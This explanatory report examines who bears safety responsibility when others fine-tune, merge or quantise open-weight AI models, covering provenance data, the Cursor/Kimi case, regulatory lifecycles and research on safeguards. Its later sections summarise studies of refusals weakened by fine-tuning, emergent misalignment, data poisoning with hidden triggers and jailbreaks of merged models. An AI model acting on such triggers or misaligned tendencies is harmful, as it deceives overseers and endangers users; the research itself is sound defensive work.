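# Who is responsible for the safety of an AI model that others modify after release

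## What happens to an AI model after its weights are released?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Meta and Google all publish such models, and many thousands of other people and companies then retrain them, combine them, shrink them and sell products that run on them, often without the original developer's knowledge. If one of those products turns out to be unsafe, several parties have helped make it, and it is not obvious who should have tested it, who should warn its users, or who should repair it. The EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR), and the software industry's methods for recording and repairing the components of a program are all relevant to this problem. Applying any of them requires some knowledge of what people do to a model after its release.

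### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, the developer's computers work through a very large body of text, compare each prediction with the token that really comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The weights contain everything that distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, including most of its tendency to refuse certain requests. At the usual two bytes each, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

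Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models this way. After launch, the developer can still watch for misuse, add a filter overnight, replace the model with a corrected version for every customer at once, cut off a single customer, or withdraw the model altogether. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the company keeps the altered weights and the same controls.

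After publishing a model's weights, a developer can release a better version and take down the original, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working. A weight file also has no built-in way to send information back to the developer. Open weights alone don't make a model fully open source. The developer may keep its data and training code private, in which case the people who modify the model don't know everything that went into it.

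### How others change a model

Fine-tuning continues training a model's finished weights on new data. The modifier needs a set of examples and some graphics processors (GPUs). For a small model and a few thousand examples, one rented GPU and an afternoon can be enough. By contrast, Harvey, a company that makes AI software for law firms, took two months and used about 150 Nvidia B300 GPUs to turn Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 into a legal model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Fine-tuning normally produces a complete new set of weights, the same size and shape as the old one. The new weights don't include a list of the data used to train them, so no such list exists unless the modifier keeps one.

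Training an adapter costs less than retraining all of a model's weights. The modifier freezes the original weights and trains a small extra set, which the software adds to them when the model runs. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two much smaller ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of 4,096 by 16 hold about 131,000 in total, under 1% as many. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, so its settings file usually names that model, which gives a better record of where it came from than most modified models have. That record lasts only until someone permanently merges the adapter into the base model and publishes the result as an ordinary model.

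Merging needs no training data at all. Someone takes two models with the same internal layout, usually two fine-tunes of one base, and does arithmetic on them. The simplest recipe is the average, weight by weight:

w(new) = ½ w(first) + ½ w(second)

Two models can be merged by averaging their weights, so a weight that is 0.30 in one parent and 0.10 in the other becomes 0.20 in the child. A common alternative takes the difference between each fine-tune and the base, and adds both differences to the base. An ordinary computer with enough memory can do this in minutes, and the person merging the models never sees either parent's training data. Merging tools use a short recipe that names the parents, but nobody is required to publish it.

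Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. At 4 bits instead of 16, a weight can take only 16 different values (with a scaling factor for each small block of weights), and a 16-gigabyte model shrinks to a little over 4 gigabytes, which a decent laptop can handle. Quantising a model takes modest hardware and sometimes a small sample of text, used to find the rounding that does the least damage. The record of the change is mostly a tag or a suffix on the file name. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, has no single marker for quantised models, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models there, identified them by searching names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

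Distillation, unlike the other methods, does not require the original model's weights. A developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The developer pays for many answers and a training run, but can use the method on closed models as well. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models this way. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent US developers are meanwhile building products on Chinese open models. Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged, so a developer who distills a model does not strictly modify it. The network-equipment company Cisco nevertheless counts distillation as "indirect descent" in its Model Provenance Constitution, a proposed definition of when one model derives from another. The document lists distillation as one of nine routes of derivation,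 and Cisco describes the link from each new version to its parent as "poorly documented".

Any of these steps can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without anyone intending it.

### Three million models, loosely labelled

The best picture of the whole population comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which covers the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face at the time and builds family trees from the tags uploaders use to declare a parent model. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) counted about 2.56 million model repositories in a 2026 snapshot. The total had passed 3 million by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's own autumn survey.

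One of the family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and had 147 members. The base model had 18 children, or models derived directly from it, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantisations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but one of them had many, and the tree ran to five generations. Some lines in other trees reach nearly 40 generations, though many trees are broad and shallow, with one popular parent and many children that have none of their own. Merges were considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivation.

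Most derived models have few users, so counting repositories overstates how much they are used. According to Hugging Face's spring survey (2026), about half the models on the platform have fewer than 200 downloads each, and the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) sorted downloads by kind of derivation and attributed 21% to fine-tuning, 16% to continued pretraining (heavier training on large amounts of general text or code) and 4% to quantisation. About 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from their base. The popular derived models do not all come from big companies. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds, was the third-largest source of derivatives in August 2026, behind Alibaba's Qwen family and Google, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research.

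Estimates of how many descendants a model has vary widely, even for the most popular family. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives in the August figures, but Alibaba put the number at more than 300,000 that same month, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The gap is probably due partly to different definitions. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives by one method and over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that uploaders had declared, so the true number of derived models must be higher. A developer that wanted to reach everyone downstream would therefore have to guess how many derivatives exist.

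Modified models tend to be less well documented than the models they are built from. A model's main document is its model card, a page describing its purpose, performance and risks. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of all models. Models with a declared parent or child nearly always had one, but this is weak evidence of good documentation, because the uploader usually declares the parent in the header of the card itself. On average, the parent's card was about twice as long as the child's, though length is a crude measure because a child's card may simply refer to its parent's. Roughly 30% of derived models had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and a card filled in by software is unlikely to include much about what the modifier tested.

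Modified models can also lose the original licence terms. Across 320,065 links between parent and child models, the two licences differed in 14.98% of cases. Not all of these are breaches, because some licences allow a modifier to choose new terms, but the direction of the changes suggests that some may be. Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the agreement as well. Yet when a child of a Gemma-licensed model carried a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither provision. Laufer and colleagues also found cases where licences that forbid commercial use were replaced by ones that allow it. Someone who downloads such a model in good faith may never learn that the restrictions existed.

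Other counts are worse, although they depend on how strict the test is. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites one study in which 96% of 1.82 million models had at least one important metadata field missing or wrong, and another of 159,000 models in which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence. The 96% reflects a strict test, since a single bad field is enough to fail a model. The 14% is the most worrying figure, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a training set from the weights. Even where a record exists, users mostly have to take the uploader's word for it, because developers rarely bind claims about training cryptographically to the file they describe, as Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos note in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026).

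Models are hardest to trace at the last step, from model to application. Hugging Face also hosts more than a million small applications, and *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* found that most of them show no structured link to any model or dataset. Commercial products are hosted elsewhere and don't have to show such a link.

### The case of Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, whose AI code editor has more than a million daily users, launched a coding model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a program on his machine and within hours found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits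 Moonshot employees with the discovery. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

Cursor substantially retrained Kimi K2.5, the 1.04-trillion-parameter model that the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names as the base for Composer 2. The report describes continued pretraining on a large body of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training favours the successful attempts. A Cursor employee said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total computation. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company had access to Kimi through the hosting firm Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership". However, VentureBeat raised the possibility that Cursor had not met the attribution requirement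 in Kimi's licence.

This case was mild, since the original developer approved and nobody reported any harm. Cursor hadn't told its customers about the base model, and they found out from a label Cursor had neglected to change. Fynn said the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception. Cursor openly named the base model for the next version, Composer 2.5, as Harvey did with its legal model.

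There will be more products like these because the savings are large. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that the cost of AI models had cut Harvey's gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026, and that the margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3.

### An invented chain, from A to F

Cursor and Harvey each modified a model and built a product on it themselves. Responsibility is harder to assign when a different party takes each step, as in the running example, which is fictional, as are its six parties.

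| Party | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trains a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights | Original developer |
| B | Fine-tunes A's model on 1 billion tokens of customer-support records that contain personal data | Modifier |
| C | Merges B's model with D's | Modifier |
| D | Fine-tunes A's model separately | Modifier |
| E | Quantises C's merged model and hosts it for others to use | Modifier and host |
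| F | Builds the hosted model into a tool that ranks job applicants | Integrator |

The parties contribute very different amounts of computation. As a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A therefore uses 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7.2 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). B uses 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth as much. C and E do no training and contribute almost no computation.

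They also know different things. A can see that people are downloading its model, but not what they do with it. B has the support records. C has two files of weights and whatever B and D chose to write on their model cards. E has C's file, which it shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4. F doesn't need to hold any weights, because it can send applications to E's servers and get rankings back. The model that ranks them is three steps removed from A's, which is more than for most models people download but far fewer than in the longest chains on Hugging Face. B tuned its model to answer customers, and nobody before F had job applicants in mind.

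## Do lifecycle frameworks assume a single responsible party?

Companies and regulators usually organise AI safety work around a lifecycle, a list of phases from planning to retirement with tasks attached to each. Most of these lists allow the work to be split among several organisations, without which they would be little help with a chain like A to F. But they tend to assume that the parties know each other, which is often not the case after an open release.

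### Phases, and who acts in them

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives one of the fuller accounts of who does what. NIST took the guide's lifecycle phases, with small changes, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and is now revising the guide. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most regulatory and standards definitions derive from the OECD's.

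Two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC cover the AI lifecycle. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989) names the phases and roles, and *AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC 5338, 2023) describes the work involved. Leading AI companies also write their own safety frameworks. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must describe in its framework who manages the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this duty in detail.

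| Framework | Phases | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| OECD lifecycle, as adapted by NIST | Plan and design; collect and process data; build and use the model; verify and validate; deploy; operate and monitor | Anyone with an active role, including those who deploy or operate the system |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Inception; design and development; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; continuous validation; retirement | Provider, producer, customer, partner, subject, authorities |
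| ISO/IEC 5338 | Processes that include validation, transition, operation, maintenance and disposal | The organisation or project that develops or acquires the system |
| Company frameworks under the EU Code | The model's whole life | Staff and management of one company |

NIST's scheme suits the invented chain because it defines tasks first and then identifies who performs them. *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, an appendix to the framework, includes creating, selecting, calibrating, training and testing models under "development", whoever does it. B, C and D all do development work on a model that A has already released. E does development when it quantises C's model and operation when it hosts the result. F is a system integrator, which NIST lists under deployment.

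NIST also acknowledges that organisations that develop a system "often will not have information about how the system may be used", and that the developer of a pre-trained model and the company that deploys it may see different risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists the recommended actions, adds that people in charge of one part of the process often can't fully see or control the others. NIST therefore does not assume a single responsible party.

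NIST does imagine a handover from one organisation to another. The appendix defines a third party by its relation to "the organization that acquires its technologies", and it has a category of procurement tasks for acquirers. Much of the practical advice is also for the acquirer. F, for instance, should keep an inventory of its AI systems, monitor the pre-trained model it builds on, and plan for the failure of any high-risk system it gets from someone else. F can do all of this because it has a supplier it can contact. Less of the advice helps A. NIST wants organisations to document the remaining risks for "downstream acquirers", which A can do on its model card, and to tell the relevant actors about incidents and errors, which A can't do for people it doesn't know about.

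During the drafting, *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, a public comment from the Center for Inclusive Change, proposed making the handover explicit. It redrew NIST's diagram with separate stages for developer and buyer, split "deploy" into market deployment and the buyer's own deployment, and added a procurement stage. The new diagram would have been clearer for an ordinary purchase, but it still has one developer and one buyer. In the chain from A to F, B both receives A's model and develops its own, and C has two suppliers that may not know C exists.

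NIST says that all the actors involved "share responsibilities" for a trustworthy system, and that each should manage the risks of whatever it develops, deploys or uses. Sensibly, this makes C responsible for the merged model, which C made. But shared responsibility doesn't settle who tests the model for bias against job applicants. B had no reason to, E may see that as the job of whoever builds the product, and F may think a published model has already been tested.

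The ISO/IEC process standard comes closer to assuming a single responsible organisation. Its abstract describes processes for use "within an organization or a project when developing or acquiring AI systems". There could still be gaps between the six parties even if each adopted the standard and did its own work properly. The terminology standard leaves more room for a handover because it has separate roles for provider, producer, customer and partner.

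Only the company frameworks assume one organisation throughout. Under the Code of Practice, a provider divides four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) among its own people and gives them the staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out. This seems unavoidable, because a company can't appoint a risk owner at another firm. These commitments concern systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes only above 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation. A's model used about a fourteenth of that, so A would probably not need such a framework.

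### Loops are not branches

Most of these frameworks are nonlinear, although people sometimes criticise lifecycle diagrams for being straight lines. NIST describes its process as iterative and lets organisations carry out its functions in any order. The ISO/IEC standards include continuous validation. According to a catalogue description, ISO/IEC 5338, *AI system life cycle processes*, also covers retraining when a system's performance decays.

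In all these cases, an organisation notices a problem, returns to the model-building phase, and replaces its system with a better version. B's fine-tuning also returns to model building, but it happens at another company and leaves A's original unchanged, so the result is two models. None of the phase lists in the table includes a step where another party takes a copy and restarts the cycle, or where someone combines two finished models into a third.

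Part of the reason is that the OECD, NIST and ISO/IEC lifecycles describe AI *systems*, whereas A publishes a *model*. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On that view, A to D pass a model along, E adds the first part of a system by hosting it, and F builds the rest.

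The distinction between a model and the system around it can decide who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues cite the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that components around the model had elicited the output. Standards bodies have been slow to address this distinction. *Amendment 1* (2025), a draft addition to ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system", which gives little guidance to someone who has a file of weights that no system uses yet.

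### The Commission's "same model" rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a lifecycle for the model itself, because the AI Act gives the providers of general-purpose models duties of their own. The Commission published them in July 2025, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a University of Trento summary, dates their formal enactment to November. The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

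Under section 2.2, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the main run on a large body of data that builds its general abilities. Smaller experimental runs before it don't count. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, before or after release. If provider A fine-tunes its own model next year, or hires B to do it, the Commission still treats the result as A's original model. If B does identical work on its own initiative, "different considerations apply", chiefly how much computation B used.

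The rule has practical consequences for the provider:

- It must keep its documentation of the model up to date throughout the lifecycle, unless an open-source exemption applies.
- Its copyright policy must cover the whole lifecycle.
- It must publish a summary of the training content for each model it places on the market.
- If the model poses systemic risk, it must assess and reduce that risk continuously.

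The advantage is that a provider can't shed its duties by retraining a model slightly and renaming it, and it doesn't have to start a new file for every update. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), earlier Commission working documents would have treated even the original provider's changes as a distinct model once they used more than a third of the original training computation. The final text dropped this threshold, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's comparison of the versions, describes the provider's later development as "never a new model".

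This rule has some odd results. Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 would count as the same model if Moonshot itself had done the heavy retraining that turned one into the other. If A quantises its model to 4 bits with a public tool, and a stranger runs the same tool on it with the same settings, the two files may be identical. Yet A's file counts as a stage in the life of A's model, while the stranger's falls under the other considerations. The rule depends on who did the work, which is reasonable for a law, rather than on what a model contains or how it behaves.

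The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has explored deciding when a modified model becomes a new one partly by measuring how far the modification changes its capabilities or its answers to individual questions. Such a behaviour-based test could give the same result regardless of who made the change.

The Commission concedes that distillation, quantisation and merging make it difficult "to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle". However, it is describing development by a single provider, where unclear boundaries do little harm because the same company is responsible for everything on either side. When C merges the work of B and D, the unclear boundaries lie between companies with different duties and different information. The Commission's guidelines are the only framework here that both mentions merging and provides for changes by outsiders, but section 2.2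 leaves outsiders' changes to another section.

### What open release takes away

All these frameworks were easier to apply when the developer kept the weights. Open release removes four things the frameworks rely on: knowledge of later changes, the power to correct the model, a single current version and a defined end of life. Each is lost at a particular step between A and F.

A doesn't learn about changes made once B has the model. A sees only another download, and the support records stay on B's computers. A's documentation can be accurate and up to date but still describe a model that F isn't using. It leaves out what B did, and under the Commission's rule B's independent work isn't part of the lifecycle that A has to document.

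Once D also publishes a model, there is no longer a single current version. B's and D's models both descend from A's, and neither replaces the other. If A then releases an improved version 1.1, it replaces version 1.0 on A's page, but B's and D's models still descend from version 1.0. C's merge belongs to both branches. An instruction to "use the latest version" would mean something different to each party.

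C's merge also defeats the power to correct. Suppose B discovers that its model sometimes repeats a customer's telephone number, retrains it, and replaces the file. If C simply averaged the two models, its file already contains half of every change that B originally made to A's weights:

w(C) = ½ w(B) + ½ w(D) = w(A) + ½ [w(B) − w(A)] + ½ [w(D) − w(A)]

B can't remove its half of that file. C could repeat the merge with the corrected model in a few minutes, but only if it hears about the problem and cares enough to act. E then has to quantise the new file and put it on its servers before F's customers benefit. NIST recommends that organisations assign responsibility for superseding or deactivating systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. E and F can both do that for the systems they run, but B can only ask others to act.

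The model has no defined end of life by the time E hosts it. ISO/IEC 22989 ends its lifecycle with retirement, ISO/IEC 5338 includes disposal, and NIST recommends a procedure for decommissioning systems safely. A can delete its model from Hugging Face and announce its retirement, but E's service will continue because E runs C's descendant from its own disks. If E ends that service, F's hiring tool stops working until F finds a replacement. F might find one quickly, since C's file is still public and another host can quantise it the same afternoon. The Commission's lifecycle has a precise beginning, but section 2.2 gives no event that ends it, only a span that includes the model's "market availability, and use".

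## What do fine-tuning and merging do to a model's safeguards?

Before publishing its model, A probably trained it to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons, and tested whether the refusals work. A ran those tests on its own weights, but B, C, D and E each produce different ones. Only experiments can show how much of A's safety work remains in the model F uses to rank job applicants.

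### Harmless data can weaken refusals

A modifier can damage a model's refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using two models that are now obsolete. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 prohibited uses, and put them to Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored the answers. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of answers with the worst possible score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's share to 19.7%, and using 1,000 didn't help further. Openly harmful training data did far more damage, but a company like B has no reason to use it.

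Newer models have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used five harmless datasets, usually 1,600 examples at a time, and ran each combination three times with different random seeds. They counted how many of 288 harmful requests each version complied with. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

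How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. With adapters on the seven conventional models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, a similar dataset called Dolly in 18, and a set of coding instructions in 15. Maths problems weakened them in only three runs, all on the same model, and medical exam questions in none. Retraining all the weights weakened refusals more than training an adapter did. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After all its weights were retrained, it complied with between 53.5% and 84.4%, compared with 34% to 59% for adapters trained on the same kinds of data.

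B cannot conclude that specialised data is safe, because other results are mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same maths problems substantially damaged safeguards, including those of Llama-3.1-8B, which kept its refusals when Cao and colleagues trained it on them. The training settings may explain the difference. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, among published medical models, UltraMedical was safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. B's customer-support records consist of open-ended answers, which seem closer to Alpaca than to maths problems, so B should probably expect its safeguards to weaken somewhat.

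Results also depend partly on chance. When Cao and colleagues changed only the random seed, compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council, therefore recommends several rounds of fine-tuning and evaluation before anyone trusts a safety estimate. This variation is a bigger problem for A, which would have to predict the effects of a stranger's training, than for B, which can test the particular file it publishes.

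To see what goes wrong inside the model, Cao and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal activations. They then applied the probe unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated the two almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in those whose refusals had held. The information that a request is harmful is still in the model, but it has less influence on the answer. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to repair such a model. It is also consistent with *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a library for auditing and repairing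 fine-tuned models and cautions that a lower refusal rate isn't evidence that a model has acquired new hazardous knowledge.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways nobody had trained for, such as a statement that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

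Two of their controls help explain this "emergent misalignment". Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than their content. They also found that the affected models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so B could get a good score on a refusal test like those above and miss the problem.

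Later studies have confirmed the effect but differ on how common it is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each, using 240 new prompts. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both seeds. They also point out that the original eight questions had been picked for their interesting answers. On a list of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6%, compared with 20% on the original eight.

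By contrast, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found large changes in some much smaller models. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, and scored each model from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001, with no clear relationship to size. Different data and test questions probably explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Ministral also lost nearly seven points of general ability, which could have inflated its score, and the adapter may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture. They used only one random seed for each combination of model and dataset.

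One result from Domingues and colleagues bears directly on F. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but discrimination worsened by 0.18 on their scale. A single misalignment score can therefore look perfect even when the model has got worse on discrimination, which matters most for a hiring tool.

In almost all these experiments, the researchers deliberately filled the training set with bad answers. When Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers to the same prompts, the effect nearly vanished. If B trains on ordinary support records, it is much more likely to weaken the model's refusals than to cause this effect. Records in which staff routinely misled customers would be more of a concern, though none of these studies tested that case.

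Researchers disagree about whether B could avoid the problem by stopping its training early. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier version of the model that had at least 90% of the intended skill and no detectable misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted, based on their own training runs, that such a simple measure would work. B could find out for its own model by saving versions during training and testing them. Predicting misalignment before fine-tuning may eventually help too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations in the original model could be used to predict alignment scores on particular questions after narrow fine-tuning.

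### Harmless alone, harmful together

B might try to protect itself by checking each batch of training data separately. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) shows how this can fail. The researchers told the small open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

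The effect was smaller with misalignment. The poisoned examples were answers that gamed a marking scheme, paired with a standing instruction to game it. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training set was clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it was only 4.5%, so an ordinary test would have missed the effect.

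Their explanation is that in the poisoned data the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together. Training can't tell which of them goes with the German, and it tends to settle on the task. Clean data shows the task without the German, which leaves the trigger. They express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

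L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c represents how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. If a is 50 and c is 1,500 (illustrative values), training on 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones gives an L of 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76.

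Suppose B buys training data from two suppliers. One generated its examples with a model that has an undetected fault, and every example carries that supplier's template. The other supplier's data is clean. Even if everyone acts in good faith and each supplier tests its own data and finds nothing wrong, B's model could still end up with a fault that appears only when the template does. Clarke and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen when a developer distils several specialised models into one.

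Reading the examples more carefully might not help. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training a model on lists of numbers written by a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 could pass on the misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. This transmission requires the two models to share a starting point. Everything in the chain descends from A's model, so B and D would meet that condition if either trained on the other's output.

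The November result has limits. Clarke and colleagues made the poisoned data themselves, used small models, and mixed all the data in one training run. They didn't test what happens when one company trains on the poisoned data and another later trains on clean data, or when someone merges the two models. The result also depended on the clean data resembling the poisoned data. When maths problems replaced that clean data, the misalignment rate was 6.0%, no higher than with the poisoned data alone.

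### Merging and quantisation

C's averaged model contains half of B's change to A's weights and half of D's, but halving a change to the weights doesn't halve its effect on behaviour. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) evaluated several popular merging methods and found that they passed on misalignment along with expertise. A classifier judged the merged models' safety from their answers to fixed prompts.

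In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges by combining each of three chat models with either a maths fine-tune or a public version with its refusals removed. They used four merging methods, each at five strengths. The percentages are the share of 400 harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Chat model | Before merging | With the maths fine-tune | With the version lacking refusals |
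|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | Between 51% and 65% | Between 51% and 65% |

The apparent improvement from the maths fine-tune was largely due to an error in scoring requests about copyright. The merging methods gave results within 3.5 points of each other, so C's choice of which models to merge matters more than its choice of method. C can test both parent models without seeing their training data.

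However, testing with fixed requests isn't enough. When Ma and colleagues tried publicly known jailbreak prompts (wordings designed to get around refusals), the Qwen maths merges failed 66% to 76% of the time and the Llama ones only 22% to 24%, although both had looked safe before. The weakness often came from the original chat model, so C could inherit a fault from A that neither B nor D caused.

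Merging two safe models can also weaken a safety skill that one of them had. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, to classify how harmful a request was and another to refuse jailbreaks. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but their classification accuracy fell to 12.9% at best. The refusal training had changed the weights more, and those changes overrode the classification training.

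Merging a model with its original base model, from before any safety training, weakens safeguards more predictably. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. It argues that such a merge adds no new risk, since the base model is already public. That is a fair point about malicious users, who could use the base model anyway, but the merge still poses a risk to an integrator who thinks it is getting the safer version.

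Merging can also repair models. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues made specialised models safer by adding back the weight changes from safety training. *SafeMERGE* does this only in the layers that fine-tuning has damaged. B or C could try either method with A's published weights.

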